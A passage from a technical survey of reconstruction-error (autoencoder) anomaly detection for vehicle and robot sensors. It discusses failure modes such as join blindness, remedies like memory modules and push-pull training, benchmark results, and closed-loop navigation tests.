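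Near the code (−4.2, −5.2), the decoder produced an image that shared some features with the training digits but did not clearly resemble any of them. Its reconstruction error was 0.014, while the lowest error on any normal image was 8.47, so any threshold that accepted a normal digit would also have accepted this image. These errors must be sums over the pixels, since a mean over pixel values between 0 and 1 cannot exceed 1.

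A model trained on the digits 0 and 1 had a low-error region between the two classes. An image from that region mixed the two digits and had an error of 0.022, while the lowest error for a normal image was 1.61. Another low-error region, at the edge of the 1s, produced an unusually slanted 1, which a detector should accept. Low error away from the training data is therefore sometimes desirable.

Bouman and Heskes report that whether the failure appeared depended on which digits they chose as normal and on the random seed that set the network's initial weights. In some runs, a low-error region vanished after one pass through the training data and reappeared after the next. They see this inconsistency as part of the problem, because someone with only normal data cannot tell whether a particular network will fail.

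The search proves that such images exist, but it doesn't measure how often a fault or an unfamiliar scene would produce one. The images came from the decoder, which makes them unusually easy to rebuild. But an attacker could run the same search. Bouman and Heskes recommend that builders search first, using gradient-based optimisation when the code is too long for a grid search.

### The "identical shortcut"

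In *Rethinking Autoencoders for Medical Anomaly Detection from A Theoretical Perspective*, Cai, Chen and Cheng (2024) prove that an autoencoder cannot learn to copy every input if its code has fewer than D/2 numbers, where D is the number of features in the layer just before the code and also in the layer just after it. They conclude that a suitably short code avoids the "identical shortcut", in which the autoencoder learns to copy whatever it receives. They reject the view, held by some researchers, that this shortcut causes these failures.

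The result is consistent with Bouman and Heskes, whose digit model failed even though its code was far below that limit. A short code guarantees that the autoencoder rebuilds some inputs badly, but those inputs need not include the anomalies that a user cares about. For example, the two-speed detector, which has a one-number code, rebuilds (20, 26) badly but copies (200, 200) perfectly.

In *Autoencoding Under Normalization Constraints* (Yoon, Noh and Park, 2021), an autoencoder trained on images of digits also rebuilt plain black images, characters from other alphabets and fragments of digits. It could not rebuild a picture of a shirt, so it had not simply learned to copy any input.

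Code length still affects detection, though a long code evidently allows an autoencoder to copy anomalies without always causing it to. *Improving Reconstruction Autoencoder Out-of-distribution Detection with Mahalanobis Distance* (Denouden, Salay and colleagues, 2018) reports results for autoencoders that were each trained on a single digit, with codes of 2 to 798 numbers, and tested with the other digits as anomalies. When 2 was the normal digit, the AUROC fell from 0.900 with a code of four numbers to 0.652 with a code of 798. When 1 was the normal digit, the AUROC was at least 0.998 at every code length, even though the longest code had more numbers than the image has pixels.

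No single code length is best for every dataset. *MedIAnomaly* (2024), a comparison on medical images, reports that datasets whose normal images vary more, such as brain scans, tend to need longer codes. Someone with only normal data can measure how well a model with a given code length rebuilds them, but not how many anomalies it also rebuilds.

### Meet, union and join

Yamaç, Mustu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Unsupervised Learning Succeed or Fail?*, offer a geometric account of why a code can be either too long or too short. They assume that normal data come in several components, and that each component is close to a flat subspace if one looks at a small enough piece of it. Three sets then describe the geometry:

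- The **meet** contains the points that belong to every component.
- The **union** contains the points that belong to at least one component.
- The **join** is the smallest flat subspace that contains all the components.

Suppose a car's sensors report the throttle and brake positions, each on a scale from 0 to 10, and a parking-brake signal that stays at 0 while the car moves. The driver never presses both pedals together, so normal readings are (t, 0, 0) when accelerating and (0, b, 0) when braking. The union consists of the throttle axis and the brake axis, the meet is the point (0, 0, 0), and the join is the whole plane in which the third number is 0.

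The reading (5, 5, 0), with both pedals half pressed, is at distance 5 from the closest normal readings, (5, 0, 0) and (0, 5, 0), but at distance 0 from the join. A detector that has learned the union can flag this reading, while one that has learned the join gives it a perfect score. Yamaç and colleagues call this failure join blindness.

A linear autoencoder that returns every input in the union unchanged also returns every input in the join unchanged. For example, if it returns (5, 0, 0) and (0, 5, 0) unchanged, linearity forces it to return their sum, (5, 5, 0), unchanged. The possible outputs of a linear map form a flat subspace, and any flat subspace that contains the union also contains the join. If the anomalies all lie in the join, they and the normal data all score 0, and the AUROC is 0.5.

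Two ReLU units are enough to solve the pedal problem. The encoder computes max(0, t − b) and max(0, b − t), and the decoder returns these two numbers followed by 0. This network rebuilds every normal reading exactly but turns (5, 5, 0) into (0, 0, 0), an error of about 7.1 in Euclidean distance. However, a network that copies t and b also has zero error on the normal data. The two networks therefore do equally well on the training objective, which is the central difficulty with reconstruction as a training goal.

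A code that is too short can cause the opposite failure, called meet preference, in which normal inputs are rebuilt badly. Suppose the normal data fall equally into M modes of operation. A signal that varies in only one mode contributes just 1/M of its variance to the combined data, while a shared signal varies in every mode. A linear autoencoder keeps the directions with the largest combined variance, so with ten modes it would keep a shared signal over a mode-specific one with nine times the variance within its mode. It would then rebuild normal changes in the mode-specific signal badly, causing false alarms. The proof assumes that each mode has an average of zero and that the mode-specific directions are perpendicular, so it shows one way this failure can occur.

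Yamaç and colleagues tested the explanation on toy data in which normal points lie on two lines and anomalies lie in the plane between them. The errors below are average distances.

| Autoencoder | Error on normal data | Error on anomalies | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, two-number code | 0.143 | 0.136 | 0.456 |
| ReLU, two-number code | 0.244 | 1.624 | 1.000 |
| Linear, one-number code | 1.386 | 1.435 | 0.422 |

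The ReLU network found the union here without any special training. This is encouraging, but it is one small example, and the two-cluster networks of Bouman and Heskes did worse.

The theory also assumes that the network always returns the possible output nearest to the input, which real autoencoders need not do. The two-unit network above turns (5, 3, 0) into (2, 0, 0), an error of about 4.2, although it could produce (5, 0, 0), which is only 3 away. The distance to the nearest possible output is a lower limit on the error, so an input that the network could return exactly may still have a high score.

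Learning the union would not prevent extrapolation either, at least when the components are whole lines. The throttle scale ends at 10, so a reading of 500 is impossible, but (500, 0, 0) lies on the throttle axis and the two-unit network rebuilds it exactly.

### Restricting the code with a memory

Gong, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Memorizing Normality to Detect Anomaly*, changed what the decoder receives. Their autoencoder stores N typical codes, m₁ to m_N, which it learns from normal data. For a new input, it compares the code with each stored item and builds a replacement:

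ẑ = w₁m₁ + w₂m₂ + … + w_N m_N

The weights are never negative and add up to 1, and more similar items receive larger weights. The decoder works only from ẑ.

A weighted average can't lie outside the range of the values averaged, which limits how far the decoder can extrapolate. If the stored speed codes lie between 0 and 40, the decoder can return at most (40, 40) for the reading (200, 200), so the error is at least 160², or 25,600. This limit on the output holds however far away the input is.

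It does not cover interpolation. If the memory for the pedal example contains (10, 0) and (0, 10), an equal mixture of the two is (5, 5), and the decoder can rebuild the forbidden reading perfectly. Gong and colleagues recognise that complicated mixtures can rebuild anomalies, so they set small weights to zero and rescale the rest. That removes mixtures of many items, but a mixture of two is already nearly as sparse as possible.

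The measured gains were modest. When each class in turn was treated as normal, the average AUROC rose from 0.962 to 0.975 on handwritten digits and from 0.571 to 0.609 on small colour photographs, which is still not far above chance. On video of a pedestrian walkway, it rose from 0.917 to 0.941. Bouman and Heskes object that a memory also makes normal data harder to rebuild and the network harder to train.

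Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Memory Augmented Generative Adversarial Networks for Anomaly Detection*, make a stronger claim for a later design. They state that most normal codes lie inside the region that mixtures of memory items can reach and abnormal codes lie outside it, which they call a strong guarantee. But an anomaly between two kinds of normal data may well have a code inside that region, as the pedal reading does.

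### Adding a distance between codes

Denouden and colleagues left the autoencoder unchanged and added a second term to the score. They had found that an autoencoder trained on the digit 0 rebuilt some other digits better than it rebuilt about half of the 0s. They reasoned that such images lie near the surface the autoencoder can rebuild, but far from the part of it that normal data occupy. Their score is

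α · D(z) + β · (reconstruction error)

where D(z) is the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far the code z is from the average normal code while allowing for the spread and correlation of the code numbers. The weights α and β put the two terms on a common scale and need only normal data.

With a one-number code, D(z) is the number of standard deviations between z and the average. If normal speeds average 20 m/s with a standard deviation of 8, the reading (200, 200) is 22.5 standard deviations away and clearly abnormal. The method takes very little computation and directly addresses extrapolation.

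The Mahalanobis distance is weak here because it assumes a single cluster. Suppose half of the pedal readings are (10, 0, 0) and half are (0, 10, 0), and the code contains the two pedal positions. The average code is then (5, 5), so the forbidden reading (5, 5, 0) has a Mahalanobis distance of 0. If the autoencoder has learned the line joining the two normal readings, the reconstruction error is also 0, and the forbidden reading gets a more normal combined score than any real reading.

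The experiments treated one digit at a time as normal, which suits the method. At the code length that was best for reconstruction error alone, the combined score raised the AUROC for eight of the ten digits, for example from 0.861 to 0.912 for the digit 3. For the digit 5, it lowered the AUROC from 0.920 to 0.802. Someone with only normal data would not know in advance whether the combined score would raise or lower the AUROC.

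### Normalising the error

Yoon and colleagues attack the cause more directly by making low error a limited resource. They define a probability density from the reconstruction error s(x):

p(x) = exp(−s(x)/T) / Ω

Here T is a positive constant, and Ω is the integral of the numerator over all possible inputs, so dividing by Ω makes the total probability 1. Training maximises the density of the normal data. Lowering the error on an anomaly increases Ω and so reduces the density of every other input.

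The two-speed detector cannot meet this condition if speeds can take any value. Its error is zero along an infinitely long line, so Ω is infinite and no valid density exists. Requiring a finite Ω rules out the failure in the linear proof. If training succeeded completely, p would equal the true density of the normal data, and the error would be low only where normal data are common.

In practice, nobody can compute Ω for images, so each training step instead lowers the error on normal inputs and raises it on samples drawn from p. Any anomaly that the autoencoder rebuilds well has a high density under p, so the sampler should eventually find it and training should raise its error.

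The guarantee depends on the sampler reaching every region of low error. An exact sampler would take far too long, and approximate ones can miss regions. In a two-dimensional test with eight clusters, samplers that started from the training data and took only a few steps never reached a region of falsely low error in the middle, so training did not remove it. Yoon and colleagues instead start from decoded codes, because an autoencoder usually rebuilds its own decoder's output well. Bouman and Heskes used a similar search to find their non-digit, but Yoon and colleagues repeat theirs throughout training. Bouman and Heskes single out this method as one that does constrain reconstruction beyond the normal data, but it does not prove that the sampler has found every region of low error.

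### Push-pull training

Yamaç and colleagues propose a remedy for join blindness that uses artificial disturbances. They take a normal input x, add a disturbance e to get x′ = x + e, and let x̂ be the reconstruction of x′. The training loss is

‖x̂ − x‖ + max(0, α‖e‖ − ‖x̂ − x′‖)

The first term pulls the reconstruction towards the clean input. The second pushes it away from the disturbed input until the distance reaches α times the size of the disturbance. If α = 0, only the first term remains and the method reduces to a denoising autoencoder.

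In the pedal example, the reading (5, 5, 0) can come from (5, 0, 0) with the brake disturbed or from (0, 5, 0) with the throttle disturbed. A denoising autoencoder trained with squared error minimises its loss by returning the average of the two clean readings, (2.5, 2.5, 0), which is itself a forbidden state. With α = 1, the push term penalises this average because it is only 3.5 from the disturbed reading, not the required 5. Returning either clean reading gives a lower total loss.

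If the push term for a disturbed input is at most ε, the formula guarantees that the input's error, measured as a distance, is at least α‖e‖ − ε. This guarantee covers only the disturbances used in training. Small random noise around (5, 0, 0) would never reach (5, 5, 0), so the builder has to know which combinations to try.

Yamaç and colleagues apply the same idea to the code in a second stage. They freeze the trained first autoencoder and train another on its codes, so that the second can remove abnormal directions that the first retained.

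They tested both stages with the digits 4, 5 and 7 as normal data and all other digits as anomalies. The reproduced Bouman and Heskes model had an AUROC of 0.866. Lengthening its code from two to nine numbers raised this to 0.893, which fits the idea that a code can be too short.

| Model with a nine-number code | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Plain autoencoder | 0.893 |
| Denoising autoencoder | 0.895 |
| Push-pull, one stage | 0.897 |
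| Push-pull, two stages | 0.909 |
| Push-pull, two stages, with masking and a sparsity penalty | 0.929 |

Of the total gain of 0.063, the longer code accounts for 0.027. The one-stage push-pull result exceeds the plain autoencoder's by 0.004, which is within the variation between random seeds. The second stage matters more, and only with push-pull, since adding it to a plain or denoising autoencoder changed nothing. (The same paper reports much larger gains on blurred and rainy photographs.)

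The benefit of the second stage also depended on which digits were normal. With 0, 2, 4, 5, 6, 8 and 9 as normal, the second stage raised the AUROC of push-pull from 0.722 to 0.816. With 1, 2, 5, 7 and 8 as normal, the AUROC rose only from 0.921 to 0.922. Yamaç and colleagues attribute the difference to the digit 1, which the first stage rebuilds easily even when trained only on other digits. By their explanation, the second stage has something to correct only when 1 is an anomaly.

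In a separate analysis of the model trained on 4, 5 and 7, the detector flagged an image if either its reconstruction error or the second stage's change to its code was too high, with the thresholds set for 5% false alarms. Reconstruction error alone caught about 12% of the 1s, and using both signals raised this to about 60%. The second signal hardly helped with the 9s, and the detector missed 87% of them, probably because a handwritten 9 looks so much like a 4 or a 7.

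## Benchmarks: comparison with other out-of-distribution detectors

Most alternatives to reconstruction error compute a score from the perception model itself instead of a second model. Researchers usually compare detectors on public image or tabular datasets, treating some classes as normal and others as anomalies, which is much cheaper than breaking or deceiving real sensors. On handwritten digits, reconstruction error works almost perfectly or rather badly depending on which digits are treated as normal.

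### Five rival scores

A classifier with K classes computes one number per class, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits l₁ to l_K into probabilities:

p_k = exp(l_k) / [exp(l₁) + … + exp(l_K)]

The **maximum softmax probability** is the largest p_k, and the detector flags an input if it is low. This is the confidence score that Hendrycks and Gimpel tested. The **energy** score uses the same logits without dividing by their sum:

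E(x) = −log[exp(l₁) + … + exp(l_K)]

High energy indicates an anomaly. Suppose a three-class model returns the logits (12, 9, 2) for one image and (4, 1, −6) for another. The differences between the logits are the same, so the maximum softmax probability is about 0.95 for both images. The energy is −12.05 for the first and −4.05 for the second, so only the energy score reflects the model's weaker response to the second image.

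Two other scores use f(x), the perception model's internal features. The **Mahalanobis distance** compares them with the average features μ_k of each class:

D(x) = min over k of (f(x) − μ_k)ᵀ S⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_k)

Here S is the covariance matrix of the features within a class. This distance uses a separate centre for each class, so it needs class labels, unlike the single-cluster version that Denouden and colleagues added to reconstruction error. The **nearest-neighbour distance**, which also needs no labels, is the distance from f(x) to the k-th closest feature list in the training set.

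The fifth score is the **negative log-likelihood**, −log p(x), where p is the density a generative model learned from the normal data. A high value means that the input is improbable under the model.

Nearest-neighbour distance would flag both the impossible speeds (200, 200) and the forbidden pedal reading (5, 5, 0), because neither is close to any normal reading. But the detector has to store and search the training data. Distances between raw images also mean little, because shifting a photograph by a few pixels can change almost every pixel value, so builders usually measure the distance between features instead.

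These scores also measure different things. Softmax probability and energy depend on how strongly the perception model favours an output. Feature distances depend on whether the model represents the input in a familiar way, while likelihood and reconstruction error depend on the input itself. Fresh snow on the verge can raise the reconstruction error of a road image even though the lane markings are clear and the steering angle is right. Conversely, the perception model may confidently label a cyclist pushing a bicycle as a pedestrian, even though this is an ordinary sight. A detector's AUROC for novel inputs therefore does not measure how well it predicts the perception model's mistakes.

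### What counts as an anomaly

*OpenOOD* (2022) tested 35 methods on a common platform and divided the anomalies into near and far. Near anomalies differ from the normal data only in content, while far anomalies also differ clearly in style. If the normal data are CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs of ten kinds of animal and vehicle, photographs of other objects are near anomalies, and textures, house numbers and handwritten digits are far ones.

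*OpenOOD v1.5* (2023) extended the comparison to nearly 40 methods on ImageNet-1K, a much larger collection with 1,000 classes. According to *Recent Advances in Out-of-Distribution Detection with CLIP-Like Models* (2025), the usual anomalies for ImageNet-1K come from four collections, one each for plants and animals, scenes, places, and textures. The anomalies must not share a category with the normal data.

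The 2023 version also introduced "full-spectrum" tests, in which familiar objects under changed conditions still count as normal. A detector should then accept a blurred photograph of a dog, even though a detector meant to find dirty lenses should flag it. A detector can't satisfy both definitions with one score and one threshold, so a ranking under one definition may not hold under the other.

### A strong result for autoencoders

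By 2022, many researchers considered autoencoders poor at detecting anomalies among varied photographs. In *Rethinking Reconstruction Autoencoder-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Zhou (2022) argued that reconstruction error is a valid score if the decoder can rebuild normal data from their codes and the new input's code lies among those codes. The second condition matters because, for example, an autoencoder without bias terms turns zeros into zeros, so it rebuilds an all-black image perfectly even if it has never seen one like it.

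A very small code helps with the second condition but makes images hard to rebuild. Zhou therefore rebuilt a classifier's features, one layer at a time, instead of the images. The encoder turns the feature vector v into one number per class, Wv, and then into softmax probabilities. One decoder rebuilds v from Wv, and another rebuilds Wv from the probabilities. The score multiplies three factors, one for the largest softmax probability and one for each decoder's error, so the method relies partly on the classifier's confidence.

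The distance also had to change. Classifiers tend to produce shorter feature lists, with smaller numbers, for unfamiliar images, and short lists tend to have small reconstruction errors. Zhou therefore divided the error by the length of the original list:

‖v − v̂‖ / ‖v‖

The table starts with an earlier autoencoder detector and lists the changes to it one by one. The normal data are CIFAR-100, small photographs in 100 classes, and the anomalies are cropped photographs from two other collections, TinyImageNet and LSUN. The last column uses the reverse definition of FPR95, which is the share of anomalies accepted as normal when the threshold accepts 95% of normal images.

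| Version | AUROC, TinyImageNet | AUROC, LSUN | TinyImageNet anomalies accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuild images | 0.892 | 0.700 | 42.0% |
| Rebuild features | 0.367 | 0.075 | 99.5% |
| Divide error by feature length | 0.986 | 0.981 | 5.9% |
| Use class probabilities as the code | 0.991 | 0.987 | 3.0% |
| Rebuild layer by layer | 0.913 | 0.913 | 0.2% |
| Add a constant to stabilise the score | 0.994 | 0.990 | 1.5% |

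Most of the gain comes from reconstructing features and dividing by their length. Reconstructing features using the ordinary distance gave AUROCs well below chance.

The full method's 1.5% is a safer figure than the 0.2% in Zhou's abstract, which is for the version without the stabilising constant and is inconsistent with the AUROC of 0.913. If a threshold accepts 95% of normal images and only 0.2% of anomalies, the score ranks at least 0.95 × 0.998, or 94.8%, of the normal-anomaly pairs correctly, so the AUROC must be at least 0.948. Tied scores may be the cause, since Zhou warns that without the constant, the score can collapse to zero even for training images. If about 17% of normal images and nearly all anomalies scored exactly zero, the AUROC would be about 0.913, but any threshold that accepted 95% of normal images would also accept nearly all anomalies, not 0.2% of them.

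Zhou's full method was also sensitive to the choice of classifier. With Wide-ResNet as the classifier and CIFAR-100 as normal data, it accepted 6.6% of resized TinyImageNet images. The two rival methods with published figures accepted 18.7% and 24.5%, although both had used stand-in anomalies in training. With DenseNet and CIFAR-10, Zhou's method accepted 14.6% of resized LSUN images, while the best rival accepted 0.8%.

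Zhou explains that the method needs a classifier that is very confident on normal images, and got one by training without weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights. This lowered DenseNet's accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 77% to 72%. The abstract claims that the method does not harm classification, which is true of the detector, because it is trained afterwards, but not of the full training procedure.

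Later work continued to reconstruct features. *Diffusion-based Layer-wise Semantic Reconstruction for Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024), for example, does so with a diffusion model.

### One normal class at a time

More recently, Yamaç and colleagues (2026) evaluated detectors that reconstruct the image itself. They treated one class at a time as normal and all others as anomalies, then averaged the AUROC over the classes. For CIFAR-100, they used 20 groups of classes.

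| Normal data | Plain autoencoder | Two-stage push-pull | Best other method listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| CIFAR-100 groups | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.79 |

Autoencoders remain weak on colour photographs, even small ones. On CIFAR-100, the best method removes attributes such as colour from an image and learns to restore them. A method that recognises which geometric transformation has been applied does almost as well. With photographs of people as the normal group, the geometric method had an AUROC of 0.92, compared with 0.65 for push-pull. The CIFAR-10 comparison leaves out both the restoration method and the geometric method, so push-pull's first place there is weak evidence that it is a good detector.

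The push-pull models learned from artificially damaged images, such as ones with rotated patches pasted in. To measure how much the push term adds, Yamaç and colleagues also trained a first-stage model that only learned to undo the damage. On digits, learning to undo the damage raised the AUROC from 0.947 to 0.985, and adding the push term raised it to 0.994. On CIFAR-10, learning to undo the damage added less than 0.004, and the push term added about 0.02.

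They checked the models every 20 training steps and kept the version that did best on a validation set with labelled anomalies. They also chose the strength of the push this way. They selected the plain autoencoder's version by the same method, so the comparison with it is reasonably fair. But as with thresholds tuned on labelled anomalies, the figures are probably higher than a builder would get in practice.

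### Tables of numbers

Many sensor systems produce rows of numbers instead of images. Bouman, Bukhsh and Heskes (2024), in *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection Algorithms on Real-world Data*, compared 33 algorithms on 52 datasets of this kind, ranging from medical measurements to network traffic. They ran each algorithm with several sensible settings and averaged the results, rather than tuning it to each dataset.

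Autoencoders ranked 14th, with a mean AUROC of 0.719. The extended isolation forest ranked first with 0.770, but its lead over the autoencoder was not statistically significant. It splits the data at random repeatedly and rates a point as more anomalous the fewer splits it takes to isolate it. PCA scored 0.700, so the autoencoder's nonlinearity added little on average.

The averages hide a large difference between datasets with global anomalies and those with local anomalies. Global anomalies lie where data are rare altogether, while local anomalies lie in regions that are sparse only compared with their surroundings. For example, speed readings from a parked car are tightly packed around zero, while those from a moving car are spread out, so a gap of 0.5 m/s between two sensors may be odd in a parked car but ordinary on a motorway.

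| Algorithm | Mean AUROC, global datasets | Mean AUROC, local datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Extended isolation forest | 0.849 | 0.646 |
| Autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.565 |
| PCA | 0.807 | 0.513 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.755 | 0.737 |

The autoencoder had an AUROC of 0.90 on a dataset of pen-written digits with global anomalies and 0.55 on a dataset made from the same digits with local anomalies, while nearest neighbours had 0.98 on both. The local version has only ten anomalies, so its figures are rough. A single reconstruction-error threshold for all operating conditions may also detect local anomalies poorly, because it ignores how precise the readings normally are in each condition.

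Unlike the usual set-up for sensors, the study gave every algorithm the whole dataset, including the anomalies, and then had it score the same data. An autoencoder can learn to reconstruct anomalies in its training data, especially if they are common, and in some of these datasets they make up over a third of the rows.

Training on data that includes anomalies can hurt other detectors more than autoencoders. On 567,498 records of web connections, including 2,211 attacks, a nearest-neighbour detector had an AUROC of 0.15 and the autoencoder had 1.00. The attacks were probably so alike that each one's nearest neighbours were other attacks, which couldn't happen if the training set contained only normal traffic.

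Bouman and colleagues also reversed the labels of two datasets because nearly all algorithms ranked the labelled anomalies as more normal than the other samples. In both datasets, the class labelled normal was the more varied one. They conclude that nearest neighbours and the extended isolation forest are enough for data of this kind. An autoencoder would need some other advantage to be worth using, such as showing which channel disagrees with the others.

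### Why simple inputs can look normal

A varied normal class is difficult for detectors because they often give the simplest inputs the lowest anomaly scores, whatever data they were trained on. For likelihood, a simple example is a model that treats an image as 784 independent pixel values, each with mean 0 and variance 1. The log density of an image is then a constant minus half the sum of its squared pixel values. That sum is about 784 for a typical image and 0 for a uniform grey one, so the grey image's log density is about 392 higher. The grey image is the most probable single image, although random draws from the model would almost never look like it.

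In the best-known example, several kinds of generative model trained on the clothing pictures in Fashion-MNIST assign higher likelihoods to handwritten digits than to clothing. The digits are thin strokes on a black background, so most of their pixels are easy to predict, whereas a coat fills the frame with texture. Detectors trained on digits usually have little trouble recognising clothing as different. The digit benchmark in *OpenOOD* uses this easier direction, with digits as normal data and clothing among the anomalies.

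Reconstruction error has a similar bias. For any given input, a ReLU autoencoder computes x̂ = Mx + k for some matrix M and vector k, so

‖x − x̂‖ ≤ ‖I − M‖ · ‖x‖ + ‖k‖

where I is the identity matrix. Zhou uses this limit to explain why short feature lists tend to have small errors. The limit is low for an input with small values, even if the autoencoder knows nothing about it.

If fog halves every pixel's difference from the average training image, then in a linear autoencoder it also exactly halves the difference between each pixel and its reconstruction. The squared error falls to a quarter, so the foggy image scores as more normal than the clear one.

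### Swapping the classes

Researchers can easily overlook the bias if they test only one direction. Finke, Krämer and colleagues (2021) tested both directions in *Autoencoders for unsupervised anomaly detection in high energy physics*, using simulated jets, which are narrow sprays of particles from high-energy collisions. Jets from light quarks or gluons, called QCD jets, usually have one bright centre. Jets from top quarks usually contain three smaller jets and look more complex.

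They turned the jets into images of 40 by 40 pixels, trained an autoencoder with a 32-number code on 100,000 jets of one kind, either QCD or top, and tested it on 40,000 of each kind. The autoencoder detected top jets well when trained on QCD jets, but it did worse than chance at detecting QCD jets when trained on top jets. The two AUROCs differed by 0.55, and the other reported figures imply that they were about 0.92 for detecting top jets and 0.37 for detecting QCD jets.

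The autoencoder could rebuild QCD jets well even after training only on top jets, because a QCD jet has few pixels bright enough to add much to the error. Early in training, it returned much the same average jet for every input. After about 100 passes through the data, it rebuilt the four brightest pixels well but still failed to reproduce most of the dimmer ones. Squared error encourages this, because missing a pixel of brightness 0.5 adds 2,500 times as much to the error as missing one of 0.01.

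Finke and colleagues then changed the brightness scale to give dim pixels more weight. Taking the fourth root of each pixel's brightness reduces the factor of 2,500 to about seven. The AUROCs below are also derived from the differences and areas between curves that they report.

| Pixel values | Top jets as anomalies | QCD jets as anomalies |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.92 | 0.37 |
| Square root | 0.92 | 0.57 |
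| Fourth root | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| All non-zero pixels set to 1 | 0.41 | 0.71 |

Taking fourth roots of the pixel values nearly removed the difference, but made performance on top jets much worse. Setting all non-zero pixels to 1 reversed the bias. Even the improved versions had not really learned what a top jet looks like. None of them detected QCD jets better than a rule that counted non-zero pixels, and when a top jet and a QCD jet had the same number of non-zero pixels, the autoencoder still didn't reconstruct the top jet better.

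Finke and colleagues recommend swapping the classes as a minimum test for any such detector. *A Normalized Autoencoder for LHC Triggers* (2022) calls a detector "symmetric" if it works in both directions without changes to its design or training. It again found that a plain autoencoder is not symmetric, and tested Yoon and colleagues' normalised training in both directions.

### Blur, rain and water

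A blurred image is the camera equivalent of a simple jet. Yamaç and colleagues trained on 8,693 sharp images and tested whether reconstruction error could detect degraded ones in 16 settings. The figures are average AUROCs.

| Degradation (settings) | Plain autoencoder | Pretrained VAE | Push-pull, one stage | Push-pull, two stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise (1) | 1.000 | 0.998 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
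| Blur (7) | 0.568 | 0.133 | 0.889 | 0.903 |
| Rain (5) | 0.440 | 0.791 | 0.946 | 0.958 |
| Underwater (3) | 0.295 | 0.449 | 0.967 | 0.985 |
| All (16) | 0.504 | 0.452 | 0.929 | 0.941 |

The VAE's 0.133 on blur means that it usually rebuilt the blurred image better than the sharp one. Under the strongest blur, its average reconstruction quality rose from 27.6 to 37.0 decibels, or about one-ninth the squared error. The VAE's code holds only about 2% as many numbers as the image, so it loses fine detail, and a blurred image has little fine detail to lose. Yamaç and colleagues took this VAE from the image generator Stable Diffusion and did not train it on their sharp images. The result therefore shows the bias clearly but is weak evidence about VAEs trained for the task.

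The plain autoencoder failed for a different reason. Its code holds 75% as many numbers as the image, so it nearly copies its input. Its reconstruction quality was 63.0 decibels on sharp images and 62.7 on the most blurred ones. The study didn't include a plain autoencoder with a shorter code, so we don't know how one would have performed.

The push-pull models learned to rebuild blurred images badly. The one-stage version's squared error was about 20 times as large under the strongest blur as on sharp images. But these models were trained on images with artificial blur, noise, lower resolution and JPEG compression. The test blur is more realistic because it comes from averaging video frames, but it is hardly a new kind of degradation.

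The blur results also depend strongly on severity:

| Blur level | Plain autoencoder | Push-pull, two stages |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.727 | 0.600 |
| 0.4 | 0.658 | 0.781 |
| 0.6 | 0.673 | 0.955 |
| 1.0 | 0.572 | 0.9996 |

At the mildest level, the plain autoencoder did better, and neither would be of much use on a vehicle.

Rain and underwater images were absent from training, so they test the detector on unseen degradations. However, the sharp images in those tests came from a different collection, DIV8K, a set of crops from very high-resolution photographs. Yamaç and colleagues acknowledge that differences in content and resolution may affect the scores.

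Judging by the reported figures, the source of the images could have a large effect on detection. The one-stage push-pull model reconstructed sharp DIV8K images at about 44 decibels, but sharp frames from GoPro, a video collection, at only 33.8. The rainy images averaged between 31.7 and 38.6 decibels. With DIV8K as the normal data, the detector would therefore probably have flagged many sharp GoPro frames as well. The AUROCs of 0.958 for rain and 0.985 for underwater images may partly reflect where the photographs came from. A fairer test would compare rainy and dry images from the same camera.

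Yamaç and colleagues describe using labelled anomalies to select the final models for the tests with one normal class. For the degradation test, they give a training schedule of 250,000 steps per stage but no rule for choosing which version to keep.

### Relabelled classes and real sensors

Except for the degradation test, all the photograph comparisons used pictures from working cameras. In these tests, a truck is an anomaly only because the researchers left trucks out of the training data. A good AUROC therefore means that the detector responds to new objects, or perhaps only to differences in how two collections were photographed. A method's rank on these tests may not hold for faults such as a row of dead pixels or a frame that arrives late.

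Relabelling also can't produce a spoofed input that consists entirely of normal values. If an attacker replays a camera frame from yesterday's drive, any of these benchmarks would label it normal, because it shows a familiar road through the same lens. The frame is false only because it arrives at the wrong time and may contradict the wheel speed, and a collection of separate images doesn't record timing or wheel speed.

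Benchmark images also stay the same whatever the detector and the perception model do. On a moving car, a wrong steering angle changes what the camera records next. If the detector misses one anomalous frame, the car can steer towards the verge, where the next frames may be further from the training data than anything in the test set.

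## Closed-loop tests on robots and simulated vehicles

In a closed-loop test, the system acts on what it senses, and its actions change what it senses next. Researchers can then judge a detector by crashes avoided, needless stops and warning time, the time between an alarm and the crash that would happen without intervention. A car at 30 miles per hour that brakes at 6 m/s² needs about 2.2 seconds and 15 metres to stop. It can stop in time if the alarm comes three seconds before it would leave the road, but not if the alarm comes one second before. Both alarms would count as correct on a benchmark of separate images.

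Warning time is hard to measure because if an alarm stops the car, nobody learns whether the car would have crashed. Most of the studies below therefore let the vehicle keep driving, record the run and apply the detector to the recording. This shows when the alarm would have come, but not whether braking at that moment, perhaps on a wet bend, would have kept the car on the road.

### Slowing down in unfamiliar places

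In *Safe Visual Navigation via Deep Learning and Novelty Detection* (2017), Richter and Roy used the alarm to control a robot. They wanted the robot to drive fast through places for which it had no map. In his doctoral thesis, *Autonomous navigation in unknown environments using machine learning* (2017), Richter explains that most planners for this task only plan through areas the robot has already mapped. If such a planner must always be able to stop the robot within a clear distance d, and the robot brakes at a rate a, the robot's speed limit is √(2ad). With 5 metres of clear space and braking at 4 m/s², the limit is 6.3 m/s.

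To go faster, the robot has to commit itself to space it has not yet measured. Richter and Roy's system does this in four steps:

1. A neural network takes in the camera image and predicts whether a planned action will lead to a collision, even if the action goes beyond the range in which the robot can measure distances well.
2. An autoencoder rebuilds the same image, and a high reconstruction error marks it as novel.
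3. If the image is familiar, the planner uses the network's prediction. If it is novel, the planner ignores the network and falls back on cautious driving.
4. The robot labels its new images itself and adds them to the training data, so an unfamiliar kind of place becomes familiar.

The system can therefore start with no training. At first every image is novel, so the robot drives cautiously, and it speeds up as it gains experience.

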